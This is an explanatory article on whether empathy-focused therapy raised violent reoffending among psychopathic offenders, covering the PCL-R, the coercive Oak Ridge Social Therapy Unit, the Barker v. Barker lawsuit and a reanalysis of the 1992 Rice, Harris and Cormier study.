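# Empathy-building therapy and violent reoffending by psychopathic offenders

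## What is psychopathy, and how is its treatment judged?

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, deceit, shallow emotion and persistent antisocial conduct. *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research* (Larsen, 2019) cites estimates that it affects about 1% of the general population and 30% of prisoners. Psychiatrists have tried to treat it since at least the 1940s, though for most of that time most of them have thought they can't. The most famous attempt took place at Oak Ridge, a maximum-security hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario, where from the 1960s an intensive programme was meant to give offenders empathy and a sense of responsibility for one another. In 1992, Rice, Harris and Cormier reported that psychopathic patients in the programme later committed more violence than comparable untreated men. Clinicians still cite this result, which critics still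 dispute, as a reason to keep psychopathic offenders out of therapy.

### From Cleckley's patients to a checklist

The modern concept of psychopathy comes from the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). According to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*, about an eighth of his patients at a Georgia state hospital fitted no existing diagnosis. They talked pleasantly and passed their mental evaluations. Cleckley drew up 16 criteria for the condition, including superficial charm, guiltlessness, dishonesty, a lack of love and anxiety, and a failure to follow any plan of life. He did not think crime was essential to it, and few of his patients were violent.

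Cleckley gave no method for applying his criteria, so two clinicians could easily disagree about the same patient. To address this, the 1980 edition of psychiatry's official manual, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), defined *antisocial personality disorder* mostly by a history of observable acts (Hecht, Latzman and Lilienfeld, 2018, *The Psychological Treatment of Psychopathy*). These acts, such as theft, vandalism and cruelty to animals, began in childhood and continued into adulthood.

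That made the diagnosis more reliable, but it also covered a much broader group. A man with a long record of fights, thefts and unpaid debts can qualify even if he feels very guilty about all of it. Rodrigo, Rajapakse and Jayananda (2010), in *The 'antisocial' person*, point out that lack of empathy was not among the DSM's criteria, although the World Health Organization's counterpart diagnosis did include it. In prisons, up to 90% of offenders meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, but 30% or fewer meet the usual criteria for psychopathy, according to figures that Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002) cite in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*. So a treatment study of "antisocial" prisoners may include very few psychopathic people. The current DSM mentions psychopathy, but only as a variant of antisocial personality disorder.

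The "usual criteria" are those of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed from the 1980s onwards. Hare started from Cleckley's list, dropped most of the traits related to good social adjustment, and added antisocial and criminal behaviour. A trained rater reads the person's records, usually interviews him, and scores each of 20 items 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (a stable feature of the person). The total runs from 0 to 40.

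Eighteen of the items fall into two groups. Factor 1 covers the interpersonal and emotional traits, which *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders* lists as glib charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow affect, lack of empathy and failure to accept responsibility. Factor 2 covers the impulsive, antisocial way of life: proneness to boredom, living off others, poor self-control, no realistic long-term goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, breaches of release conditions and a varied criminal record. The other two items are promiscuity and many short marriages.

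Factor 1 accounts for at most 16 of the 40 points, so someone with none of its traits, such as a remorseful and honest man whose life is chaotic, could in principle score 24. Two people with the same total can therefore be quite different, and Factor 1 matters most for a question about empathy.

Researchers use different cut-off scores for psychopathy. Hare's cut-off for North American prisoners was 30. European offenders score lower on average, so many European researchers use 25. Raters who work from files alone, as the Oak Ridge researchers did, tend to give high scorers slightly low totals, and *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* gives this as the reason for using about 25 when nobody has interviewed the person. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* uses a cut-off of 20, because only 26% of an earlier German forensic sample had reached 25.

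The choice of cut-off can change a study a great deal. In *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, one man out of 35 scored 30 or more and another four scored between 25 and 29, so the "psychopathic" group has one member with a cut-off of 30 and five with a cut-off of 25. Psychopathy seems to come in degrees, so there is no natural cut-off. Larsen also warns that a PCL-R score is a proxy for a condition whose causes nobody has established, much as a blood sugar reading is evidence of diabetes and not the disease itself. Some high scorers presumably don't have the condition.

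### Two kinds of empathy

Rodrigo and colleagues define empathy as the ability to "recognise and share another's emotional state". Recognising and sharing are different abilities, which psychologists name separately. *Cognitive empathy* means working out what another person thinks or feels. It largely overlaps with *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others. *Affective empathy* means responding to another person's feeling with a corresponding feeling of one's own.

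Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels, and affective empathy is sharing the feeling. Suppose a woman at a supermarket till can't find her bank card while a queue builds up behind her. The man next in line shows cognitive empathy if he understands that she is embarrassed, and affective empathy if he also feels some embarrassment himself. Without affective empathy, he would understand her situation just as well, including that she would now agree to almost anything that got her out of the shop.

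A common claim about psychopathic people is that they have cognitive empathy (understanding what others think and feel) but lack affective empathy (sharing those feelings). This fits the checklist reasonably well, because it is hard to manipulate people without some idea of what they are thinking. But the claim may be too simple. Rodrigo and colleagues describe brain research that suggests psychopathic people have some difficulty appreciating other people's emotions, especially fear. If the claim is even roughly right, "teaching empathy" is an ambiguous aim, because practice at working out what other people feel would exercise an ability the patient already has and might not lead the patient to share those feelings.

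### Why clinicians tried therapeutic communities

Talking therapy normally relies on patients being unhappy with themselves and able to form a bond with the therapist. In the standard description, psychopathic patients are neither. Cleckley noticed that his psychopathic patients did not seem to find anything wrong with their own attitudes, and he took this as a sign that treatment would be futile. In the preface to the fifth edition of his book, he wrote that he "still [had] no effective treatment to offer". In a passage from the 1988 edition, which Psychology Today reproduces in *Is Psychopathy Treatable?*, he reported that after more than three decades he had seen patients whom the courts or hospitals had kept in treatment for years, and that therapy had failed with every one of them.

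This opinion lasted. Larsen cites a 1993 survey of 515 British forensic practitioners in which 1% thought the condition was always remediable, while most thought only some patients could benefit. But Cleckley's evidence was his clinical impression of patients he had followed, with no similar untreated patients for comparison. That is too weak a basis for concluding that treatment either works or fails.

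A *therapeutic community* is a residential treatment that relies mainly on patients' life together, including their confrontation of one another, rather than on an individual therapist. Patients run much of the daily routine, and all patients and staff meet daily to settle conflicts and make rules. Staff also model decent behaviour and challenge disruptive conduct when they see it. Hecht and colleagues trace the idea to Jones, who proposed in 1952 that psychopathic inmates might learn to take responsibility for their actions in an encouraging environment. In 1970, Hare suggested that reshaping the social environment might change psychopathic traits as well as behaviour.

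Therapeutic communities appealed to clinicians partly because a charming liar can probably fool a therapist he sees for an hour a week, but will find it harder to fool thirty other offenders he lives with. Clinicians were also running out of conventional options. One of them, Fox, wrote in 1961 that "something unusual, unorthodox, and unexpected" was needed just to begin a relationship with such a patient. Early reports from therapeutic communities were encouraging, but Hecht and colleagues find that some did not separate psychopathic patients from the rest, and others had no untreated group or barely described the treatment. No one explained very clearly how communal living was supposed to change a personality.

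### What counts as success

In 2002 the psychologist Randall Salekin pooled 42 studies of treatment for psychopathy and found that on average 62% of treated patients had benefited, compared with 20% of people in control groups. At face value, this refutes Cleckley. Harris and Rice, who had both worked on the Oak Ridge follow-up, replied that few of the studies had comparison groups, that few measured crime or violence, and that patients were frequently counted as having benefited because their therapist thought they had.

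A therapist's opinion of whether treatment worked is weak evidence in most fields, and weaker still for psychopathic offenders. The PCL-R manual warns that many psychopathic prisoners feign progress in treatment, convince therapists and parole boards that they have reformed, and behave as before once released. Larsen fairly objects that this is anecdotal, but there are other reasons to doubt therapists' ratings. Lying, charm and manipulation are part of what defines psychopathy, and patients have months of conversation in which to use them on the therapist. Therapists also want the therapy to have worked, which may bias their ratings.

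Reoffending, or *recidivism*, is harder to fake because police and courts produce the record, usually without knowing who attended which programme. Harris and Rice (2006), in *Treatment of Psychopathy*, call criminal and violent behaviour "clearly the most important outcomes" from the standpoint of social policy. Salekin would add work, relationships and other parts of a person's life. Studies of dangerous offenders mostly measure *violent recidivism*, meaning a new violent offence after release that appears in official records.

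Official records miss many violent offences, because a conviction requires a victim who reports the crime, police who identify the offender and a prosecutor who can prove the case. Victims of violence at home often don't report it. A man who moves abroad, dies or goes back to prison for theft may also look like a success unless researchers allow for the time he was free to offend. These gaps can bias a comparison between former patients and former prisoners. If therapy made some men better at avoiding arrest, the records would understate the harm it did, and if the authorities watched former patients more closely, the records would overstate it. Violent recidivism is also at best an indirect measure of manipulation, since a man who talks his sister out of her savings may have no recorded offence.

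### Predicting violence and causing it

Psychopathic offenders reoffend more than other offenders, and few people in the field doubt it. *Notes on Psychopathy*, a forum post of excerpts from the research literature, quotes figures from a 2005 book by Blair and colleagues. In one study of 299 offenders, 65% of those with psychopathy were reconvicted within three years, against 25% of the rest. Among Swedish forensic patients, 66% of those with PCL-R scores above 25 reoffended violently, against 18% of the rest.

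These predictions about people don't show whether therapy works. Suppose a programme treats and releases 100 psychopathic and 100 non-psychopathic men, and within ten years 60 of the psychopathic men and 30 of the others have committed a new violent offence. The psychopathic men might already have been twice as likely to reoffend when they arrived, so the difference doesn't show that the programme failed with them or made them worse. Judging its effect on them requires an estimate of how many similar psychopathic men would have reoffended without it, and the figure for the non-psychopathic men doesn't provide one.

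| Invented case | Treated psychopathic men who reoffend | Untreated psychopathic men who reoffend | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 15 fewer violent offenders |
| B | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | none |
| C | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 15 more violent offenders |

The treated men behaved the same way in every row. Only case C is an *iatrogenic effect*, harm that the treatment causes, and nobody could tell it from case A without the untreated column.

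Including untreated non-psychopathic men shows whether the programme affects ordinary offenders differently from psychopathic ones. Suppose 40 of 100 untreated non-psychopathic men reoffend, compared with 30 of 100 treated ones. In case C, the programme then helps ordinary offenders and harms psychopathic ones. A researcher who combined the two groups would count 90 violent reoffenders among 200 treated men and 85 among 200 untreated men, and would probably report that the programme had very little effect.

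Studies of treatment have often lacked an untreated comparison group. Skeem and colleagues describe a follow-up of 106 patients from a therapeutic community in Saskatoon, in which the psychopathic men were more likely to be reconvicted than the others. They note that without an untreated group, the study can't show whether treatment affected reoffending. Comparing people who finish a programme with those who drop out doesn't solve the problem. In a study of adolescent sex offenders that they also cite, 30% of the high scorers who completed treatment reoffended violently, against 80% of those who did not complete it. The difference could reflect a large benefit of treatment, or the boys who dropped out could have been more dangerous to begin with.

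The best remedy is to assign people to treatment at random, so that the groups differ only by chance. Prisons and secure hospitals rarely allow this, and staff instead place men in programmes because of their behaviour or because a bed is free. The next best option is a *matched comparison*, in which researchers pair each treated person with an untreated person who is similar in characteristics such as age and criminal history. Matching can deal only with differences that researchers thought of and had records for.

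D'Silva, Duggan and McCarthy (2004), in *Does treatment really make psychopaths worse?*, found 24 studies of PCL-R scores and response to treatment. Only three were designed in a way that could show whether treatment makes psychopaths worse, and none of the three met the reviewers' standard for an acceptable study. In 2002, Skeem and colleagues had found only two controlled studies of whether psychopathy changes the effect of treatment on reoffending. Neither used random assignment, and one was the Oak Ridge follow-up.

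## What was done to patients at Oak Ridge?

The treated men in the 1992 follow-up had been treated in the Social Therapy Unit (STU), a self-contained part of Oak Ridge that ran from the mid-1960s until the hospital restructured it in 1983. Its founders set out to build a therapeutic community, and empathy training was only part of the program. They also gave patients hallucinogens, locked groups of them naked in a small room for days, and let patients punish one another for bad posture.

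Much of the evidence comes from *Barker v. Barker* (Morgan, 2020), the trial judgment in a lawsuit that 28 former patients brought against Ontario and two of the unit's psychiatrists. Justice Morgan heard 38 witnesses and had about 120,000 pages of documents. The former patients were seeking damages and recalling events up to fifty years old, so their testimony calls for some caution. But the founders described the drugs, the nudity and the handcuffs in their own papers and let television crews in to film.

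### The founders and their theory

Until 1960 Oak Ridge mostly held men for life, and used sedatives, electroshock and occasional psychosurgery to make them easier to manage. Barry Boyd, who became superintendent that year, hoped to end this "warehousing" of patients, according to *The Strange Case of Oak Ridge and the Question of Historical Memory*, an essay by Cayley, a friend of the psychiatrist Elliott Barker. Boyd hired Barker in 1965, and Barker founded the STU and ran it in its first years. Another psychiatrist, Gary Maier, ran it for much of the 1970s.

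All 28 plaintiffs had come to Oak Ridge involuntarily. Courts had found some not guilty by reason of insanity, and others came from prisons or under mental health law. Their offences ranged from car theft to killing. Barker wrote in 1968 that he had selected a group of patients for their verbal ability and that most were fairly intelligent offenders aged 17 to 25. Waggish's *Freud and Nude Psychotherapy for Criminal Psychopaths* reproduces the passage from Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*. Some patients were younger, including one plaintiff, Danny Joanisse, who was 14.

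Most patients had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or psychopathy. This was long before the PCL-R, and the staff used the word "psychopathy" loosely. The English psychiatrist John Gunn, who visited in about 1970, asked what offence one "psychopath" had committed and learned that the man had repeatedly stolen money from his mother.

Boyd and Barker didn't have the staff for conventional psychotherapy. Douglas Tate, a psychologist who later directed the unit, testified that there were three nurses for 150 patients. A therapeutic community needed fewer professionals, so Barker adapted Jones's model and combined it with the philosophy of Martin Buber, who believed that people truly meet only when they speak to each other without pretence.

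Barker set out the theory in "Buber Behind Bars" (1968), which he wrote with Mike Mason, a patient who had killed his girlfriend. They argued that mental illness is basically a breakdown in communication, and that honest encounters with other people help most. Patients could provide these encounters, in some ways better than professionals could. On this theory, a violent man who learned to communicate would need violence less.

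Patients were guarded, and many saw nothing wrong with themselves, so the STU first tried to break down their defences through confrontation, drugs and close confinement. This was meant to make a patient anxious and less guarded, so that he would have to deal honestly with the people around him, who would help him make sense of what came up. Barker and Mason considered force legitimate when patients did not recognise their illness and would stay locked up until they changed. In a 1975 BBC interview, Boyd disliked the word "brainwashing" but agreed that the unit used similar techniques, including group pressure, drugs and sleep deprivation.

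Morgan noticed that the two psychiatrists had thought hard about how to break a personality down, but that neither had described in any detail how to rebuild one.

### Patients in charge of patients

Barker and Mason wrote that staff were "by decree" not expected to discuss patients' feelings with them, because therapy was the patients' job. They reasoned that a professional could offer an hour now and then, while other patients were there all day.

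Patients also ran the committees that governed the ward. If one man hit another, a Clarification Committee investigated. A Treatment Committee could then decide that illness had caused the attack and recommend a drug, or a Sanction Committee could decide that it was deliberate and recommend a punishment. Staff had a say only at the end, in a joint committee that approved the recommendation. The Treatment Committee also paired patients for conversation, judged who was dangerous and approved the "patient-teachers" who watched over drugged men.

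Tate agreed under cross-examination that nine times out of ten these teachers were psychopaths, and that the programmes ran mostly without professional supervision. A man whose diagnosis implied that he was manipulative and callous could therefore hold power over a psychotic and frightened patient. Barker intended some of this, pairing withdrawn schizophrenic patients with dominant psychopathic ones because he believed each would draw something out of the other.

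The conversations could be brutal. Barker and Mason wrote that telling a suicidal patient he could go and hang himself for all the speaker cared would be considered a "heinous crime" in most hospitals. In the STU it was acceptable, because the patient had to come to terms with the reality of other people's indifference. This seems unlikely to teach the speaker empathy.

Handcuffing patients together came closer to that aim. When a patient seemed likely to hurt himself or someone else, the unit often handcuffed him to another patient instead of shutting him away. The pair could spend sixteen hours a day together. Committees sometimes deliberately chose an enemy, on the theory that he would learn to care for the man he was attached to. Barker also thought the helper would enjoy being useful for once. Joanisse testified that at 14 he spent several days cuffed to a man who had murdered a child.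 Stephen Hucker, a psychiatrist who testified for the defence, conceded that this could have done lifelong harm.

### Drugs and the Capsule

Barker called his drug programme Defence Disruptive Therapy. It used amphetamines, alcohol, the sedative sodium amytal, and scopolamine, which causes delirium in large doses. In one regime, staff injected patients with an amphetamine and scopolamine twice a day for four days.

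In a 1969 paper, Barker and two co-authors reported that patients' standing pulse usually rose to between 140 and 160, that they ate little and slept little or not at all, and that most became paranoid and some hallucinated. Barker thought the most useful effects came later, when patients were more anxious, more sensitive and "less well defended" for up to two months. John Bradford, a psychiatrist who testified for the former patients, considered the drugs especially dangerous for people with schizophrenia, because each psychotic episode can make recovery harder.

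The programme began using LSD in 1967. Barker and Buck (1977), in *LSD in a Coercive Milieu Therapy Program*, described giving it to 30 patients, usually in a single dose of 500 micrograms. They accepted only men who badly wanted the drug and whom other treatments seemed unlikely to help, and each man had to get written consent from his next of kin. At first, a psychiatrist, a nurse and a friend interviewed the patient on a hospital bed and showed him family photographs. Patients tended to experience guilt, death and scenes with their parents. The team then tried cushions, incense and Beatles music, and patients had much more pleasant experiences.

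Barker and Buck concluded that the interviewer was largely shaping the experience, so they tried to do without one. The final version looks more like an exercise in empathy than most of the programme. A patient spent two days alone with a chosen friend before the injection, going over the parts of his personality that troubled him most. The friend was told to give no direction or interpretation and to attend to him "as empathically as possible". Afterwards the two watched the recording together.

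Barker and Buck acknowledged that the results were unimpressive. Every patient said he had gained important insights, but nobody else could see any improvement or deterioration in his mental state or behaviour. Six of the 18 patients classed as psychopathic punched, kicked or grabbed at someone during a session. By 1976 all but one of the 30 patients had left Oak Ridge, but no one attributed this to the LSD. About a third of those released had been in further trouble.

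Maier was more enthusiastic. His preparatory reading list included the *Tibetan Book of the Dead* and Timothy Leary, but no medical literature. In 1975 he injected 26 men on one ward with LSD in a single session. The attendants, who were responsible for security, rebelled, and the incident led to the decline of the drug programme.

The LSD sessions eventually moved to the Total Encounter Capsule, a windowless, soundproof, eight-by-ten-foot room that Barker had developed by mid-1968. The room had no furniture, the toilet was in the open, and the light was always on. Patients drank liquid food through straws in the wall while other patients watched them through a one-way mirror and on closed-circuit television. Barker and a colleague, Alan McLaughlin, wrote in 1977 that groups of naked patients had stayed in the room for up to eleven days, though Bradford put the maximum at fourteen.

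Barker said the patients were naked because they might use clothing as a weapon, and because a Californian psychologist had suggested that people who uncovered their bodies might also uncover their minds. But the Californians who tried nude therapy in the 1960s were volunteers who could go home, whereas the Capsule locked violent men, sex offenders and teenagers in together. Another defence expert, Graham Turrall, agreed that forced nudity would degrade anyone and said the degradation was intended, because it weakened patients' defences.

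### Punishment and the way out

Patients who disrupted the programme went to the Motivation, Attitude and Participation Program (MAPP), which the plaintiffs unanimously called the worst part of the STU. Each patient first spent three or four days alone in a bare cell, wearing a heavy sack gown. He then joined a group that sat on a hard floor with legs straight out and fingers intertwined. A 1977 evaluation for the Ontario Ombudsman, by Butler, Long and Rower, described sessions of about four hours in which a patient could move only four times, and only with the patient-teacher's permission. He earned his clothes and a cushion through good behaviour. He could leave only after fourteen perfect days in a row, and a slip of the tongue could stop a day from counting as perfect.

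Patients could be sent to MAPP for hitting someone, for suicidal behaviour or for not mixing enough with others. Allen McMann, who came to Oak Ridge at 16 and whose worst offence until then was stealing a car, was first sent to MAPP in 1975 for a "non-caring attitude" around a patient who was talking about escape. By June 1977 he had been in MAPP eight times. That month, staff recorded sexual contact in the Capsule between McMann, still a teenager, and a much older patient who had killed. They sent McMann to MAPP but not the older man, who had stayed calm. McMann later testified that he was sexually assaulted at Oak Ridge, and he described lasting anger. Some researchers suspect that such anger contributed to former patients' violence.

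Cooperative patients could be promoted to observer, committee member or teacher. Barker said he liked MAPP's teachers to be former troublemakers who knew all the tricks. Promotion also mattered for release. Maier called the programmes the "principal door to freedom" and said that patients who refused to take part could expect to spend a decade or more in maximum security. A patient therefore had a strong reason to show insight and concern for others, whether or not he had either.

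Many patients signed consent forms, and some asked for the drugs. Maier denied that he or his colleagues ever told anyone to join a programme to get out. But under oath he agreed that he, Boyd and Barker had believed they could apply the treatments without a patient's agreement. Morgan concluded that consent in the STU fell well below the ethical standards of the time.

### How much of it was empathy training?

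The founders' aims and the coercion often belonged to the same practice, as this table of the main elements makes clear.

| Practice | What the founders hoped it would teach | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups and committees | Honest talk and responsibility for others | Verbal attacks, and power to punish other patients |
| Handcuffed pairs | Care for a particular person | Loss of privacy, sometimes beside an enemy |
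| Disruptive drugs | Openness and insight into oneself | Delirium, paranoia and lost sleep |
| LSD with a friend | Insight, with practice in listening for the friend | Pressure to volunteer |
| Capsule | Sustained, direct encounter | Forced intimacy and constant surveillance |
| MAPP | Willingness to take part | Isolation, enforced stillness and fear |

Patients were asked to attend to somebody else only in the groups, the pairs, the Capsule and the LSD sessions where they served as the friend. Even there, they mostly practiced observing, confronting and managing people, and the founders seem to have assumed that they would then come to share those people's feelings. Patients received different mixtures of these elements, so comparing treated and untreated men can test only the program as a whole.

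### Jim Motherall's three years

James "Jim" Motherall arrived from Kingston Penitentiary in September 1973, aged 23, while serving a sentence for hitting a 15-year-old girl with a tyre iron. He had also choked several women, and said he was trying to hurt his mother when he attacked them. Maier diagnosed him with antisocial personality disorder.

Hospital records list two stays of more than a day in the Capsule for Motherall, both for LSD, so he spent only about a week of his nearly three years at Oak Ridge in it. He also received scopolamine for about three weeks, with an amphetamine on some days to keep him awake, and an amphetamine combined with an antidepressant for seven weeks. Motherall, who died in 2018, testified in pre-trial questioning that he had seen toilet paper turn into rats and had talked to a Coca-Cola can.

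He thought it was foolish to lock seven violent men in a room and ask them to go to their darkest places. In his view the patients "got better at being defensive, not worse", the opposite of what the theory predicted. He had signed the consent forms, but said he would have signed one agreeing to jump off the roof if it had got him out a day sooner.

One entry in his file fits the founders' hopes better. In September 1974, during the seven-week drug course, he twice became emotional while telling his conversation partner how he had attacked an 11-year-old girl. Once, he cried, said he was totally confused, and spent a few hours in a cuff. His reaction could have come from remorse, the drugs, or both.

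He left in August 1976. The next year he was sentenced for choking a neighbour, in 1979 he was convicted of another assault on a woman, and in 1985 he tried to kill a customer in the shop where he worked. He had been choking women since he was about 17, so this record can't show that the STU made him worse, though it didn't stop him. Motherall credited his eventual recovery to treatment at Stony Mountain, a federal prison in Manitoba. After his release in 2003 he breached a court order once and did not otherwise offend, but he was by then in his fifties, when most violent men offend less anyway.

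### The founders' defence

The best argument for the founders is that their patients had little to lose. Most faced indefinite custody, with sedation instead of treatment. Maier agreed that Barker had told him society saw these men as "throade away people" for whom anything would be an improvement. Hucker, in a 2003 report for the defence, called the STU a pioneering attempt to treat people whom others considered untreatable. The Ombudsman's evaluators described the programme as exciting and as having "the hallmark of being right", but they also called MAPP remorseless and open to abuse.

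The attitudes of the 1960s partly explain what was done at Oak Ridge. Vernon Quinsey, a psychologist who became its first director of research, testified that younger staff shared the counterculture's faith in LSD and that patients often asked for mind-altering drugs. A local committee had reviewed the ethics of the LSD project, and the government allowed the purchase of the drug. Barker and Buck were also more candid about their results than many enthusiasts for a new treatment.

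Patients' own praise is weaker evidence. Barker reported that 90% of patients found the Capsule helpful, but the men believed their release depended on cooperating. Reginald Barker, a plaintiff unrelated to the psychiatrist, had written to a local newspaper praising the LSD programme. At trial, he said LSD was "a cure to get me out of the hospital" when a lawyer asked whether he had thought it was a cure for psychopathy.

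The harshest practices were unusual for their time. Thomas Gutheil, a Harvard psychiatrist who testified for the defence, had never heard of anything like the Capsule in a secure hospital. Hucker, who had led a review of Oak Ridge in the mid-1980s, testified that he and his colleagues would have closed the programme if it had started then.

### The lawsuit

Former patients sued in 2000. In 2003 a judge refused to allow a class action because their experiences differed too much, and 28 of them continued with individual claims. In June 2017 they won without a full trial, and the judge described three central parts of the programme as torture, according to BizOMadness (2017), a blog critical of psychiatry. The Ontario Court of Appeal reversed that judgment in 2018 and sent the case to trial, so the 2017 ruling has no legal force.

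At the trial, Morgan found that the programmes were both experiments and treatment, and poor examples of each, rejecting the plaintiffs' claim that they were purely experiments and the government's claim that they were purely treatment. He held the government liable to all 28 plaintiffs, and one or both of the doctors liable to 27 of them, for breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in the interests of someone who depends on you) and for assault and battery. He found that 18 of the plaintiffs, including Motherall and McMann, had suffered some long-term harm and the other ten only short-term harm.

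The defence experts had argued that most of these men's lives would have gone much the same way without Oak Ridge. Morgan sometimes agreed about the course of a man's life but still found that the programme had left him in more pain. He was judging 28 people who chose to sue, several of whom had schizophrenia. His findings are good evidence that the STU hurt patients, but they can't establish whether it made psychopathic men more violent.

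McKiernan (2022) reported in *Court of Appeal decision 'monumental victory' for psychiatric patients* that damages ranged from $1,000 to $2.7 million per person. The government and the doctors appealed. In July 2022 the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of breach of fiduciary duty but overturned the doctors' liability for assault and battery, according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal Summaries* (2022). The court also found a serious factual error in the assessment of four plaintiffs' claims, but it did not change the amounts of damages.

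The appeal judges did not accept the signed consent forms as a defence. They held that a patient can consent to a breach of this kind of duty only if he knows his rights and all the material facts (Hull & Hull, *Final Nuggets on the Fiduciary Relationship from Barker v. Barker*, 2022). In March 2023, 23 years after the patients first sued, the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal (*His Majesty the King in Right of Ontario v. Reginald Barker*, 2023).

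## Did the programme raise violent reoffending?

The lawsuit was about harm to the patients. Rice, Harris and Cormier addressed a separate question in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths* (1992), and reported that the STU led its psychopathic patients to hurt more people after they left. They are probably right that there was an increase, but the study was small and not randomised, and the true increase could easily be much smaller than they reported.

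### The two groups of men

The treated group was 176 men who had each spent at least two years in the programme during its busiest decade. The researchers used records of treatment, releases and later crimes that had already happened. For most of the 176, they found an untreated man of similar age, criminal history and *index offence* (the offence that had put him in custody).

Nearly all the untreated men had criminal convictions and had served prison sentences. They had presumably been in contact with a hospital too, if only for an assessment, since Skeem and colleagues call them untreated patients and report that the psychopathy scores came from hospital files.

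The study therefore measures the effect of the STU relative to prison, not the effect of the STU alone. If prison makes ordinary offenders worse, for example, the STU would look good with them because it kept them out of prison. This was the right comparison for an official deciding where to send someone in 1970, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know what the therapy itself did.

The men's average PCL-R score was 19, and the researchers classed those who scored 25 or more as psychopathic. According to Larsen, that gave 92 psychopathic men, 46 treated and 46 untreated. The researchers then looked for new offences in police and hospital records, which covered a little over ten years on average. They counted how many men reoffended violently, so the results don't show how often those men did so or how badly they hurt people.

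### The results

Skeem and colleagues give all eight reoffending rates. The intervals in the last column of this table are approximate. They account only for chance and assume 46 psychopathic men and 100 other men in each group.

| Men and outcome | Treated | Untreated | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic, violent offence | 77% | 55% | +22 | +3 to +41 |
| Others, violent offence | 22% | 39% | −17 | −30 to −4 |
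| Psychopathic, any offence | 87% | 90% | −3 | −16 to +10 |
| Others, any offence | 44% | 58% | −14 | −28 to 0 |

The rate of violent reoffending was 22 percentage points higher with treatment among the psychopathic men and 17 points lower among the others, a difference of 39 points. The two effects nearly cancel out in the whole sample, where about 39% of treated men and 44% of untreated men reoffended violently.

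General reoffending did not rise among the psychopathic men, but it had little room to rise, since 90% of the untreated ones reoffended. The rate among the treated ones was 87%, but more of them reoffended violently (77%, compared with 55% of the untreated ones). If every violent reoffender also counts as a general one, about 89% of the treated psychopathic men who reoffended did so violently, compared with 61% of the untreated ones. Among the other men who reoffended, the violent share was lower with treatment (50%) than without it (67%).

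So the programme does not appear to have caused psychopathic men to reoffend when they otherwise would not have. If it did harm, it was mainly by leading men to commit violent offences when they would otherwise have committed only non-violent ones, such as theft or fraud.

Rice and colleagues thought it remarkable that the programme had changed the psychopathic men's violence at all, even for the worse. A treatment that made such people more violent would be evidence against the belief that nothing can change them.

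### How much of the rise could be chance?

A rise of 22 percentage points among 46 men amounts to about ten men. To estimate how far chance alone could move that figure, we first calculate the variance of each group's reoffending rate, which is the share of men who reoffended times the share who didn't, divided by the number of men. This is 0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 46, or 0.00385, for the treated psychopathic men and 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 46, or 0.00538, for the untreated ones. The variances add up to 0.00923, and the square root of that, 0.096, is the standard error of the difference. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 19 points.

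The interval for the rise therefore runs from about 3 to 41 percentage points. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole result, but the data are compatible with both an increase too small to matter much and an increase from 55% to 96%.

Even this interval is approximate, because the published percentages don't match groups of 46 men. No whole number of men out of 46 comes to 77% (35 would be 76% and 36 would be 78%) or to 55% (25 would be 54% and 26 would be 57%). Science News' *Rehab for psychopaths* gives the treated rate as 78%, which would fit 36 men out of 46, but it keeps 55% for the untreated men. Groups of 44 or 47 would produce both 77% and 55%, so the real groups may have been slightly smaller or larger than 46.

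Accounts of the whole sample also differ. Larsen counts 176 treated men and 146 untreated men, while others describe 146 matched pairs. The most likely explanation is that 30 of the treated men had no match.

The result holds despite these discrepancies, but they affect how secure it looks. If 35 of the 46 treated men and 26 of the 46 untreated men reoffended violently, the rise is about 20 percentage points, with an interval of 1 to 39. With counts of 36 and 25, the rise is 24 points, with an interval of 5 to 43. With counts of 35 and 25, the interval would have included zero if two fewer treated men had reoffended violently.

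Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With groups of this size, a difference had to reach about 19 points before its confidence interval excluded zero. If the true rise was 10 points, the researchers could have detected it only by measuring a rise nearly twice as large. People remember this study because its result was striking, which is a reason to expect the real rise was below 22 points.

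The evidence that the programme affected the two kinds of men differently is stronger. The effects differ by 39 points, with a standard error of about 11.5 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 16 to 62. This difference is less likely to be a chance result of dividing the sample in many ways, because psychopathy was an obvious way to divide it. Many people had thought the programme especially suitable for psychopathic offenders.

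### The 77% figure on its own

In a 1991 paper about predicting violence, the same three researchers had already reported that 77% of psychopathic men committed a new violent offence. They had followed 169 men who had left a maximum-security psychiatric hospital, again for about ten years on average, and 40% of the whole group committed a new violent offence. The checklist alone predicted violence at least as well as any combination they tried of the men's childhoods, adult histories, index offences and behaviour in the hospital. Psychopathic men also continued to reoffend at a higher rate than the others after age 40.

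Skeem and colleagues treat the 1991 and 1992 papers as parts of one evaluation, and the 169 men in the 1991 paper were apparently much the same people as the treated group in the 1992 paper. The 1991 paper is therefore not separate evidence that the programme did harm. It also had no untreated comparison group.

The case for harm depends much more on whether the untreated men's 55% rate of violent reoffending shows how the treated men would have done without the STU. If 70% of the treated men would have been violent anyway, most of the difference between the groups would not be due to the STU.

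The 1991 figures allow a rough check on the number of treated psychopathic men. If 22% of the non-psychopathic men in that sample were violent again, as in the 1992 study, about 55 of the 169 men must have been psychopathic for the overall rate to reach 40%. Using 55 instead of 46 narrows the interval for the rise in violent reoffending very slightly, to between 4 and 40 percentage points.

### Were the untreated men similar enough?

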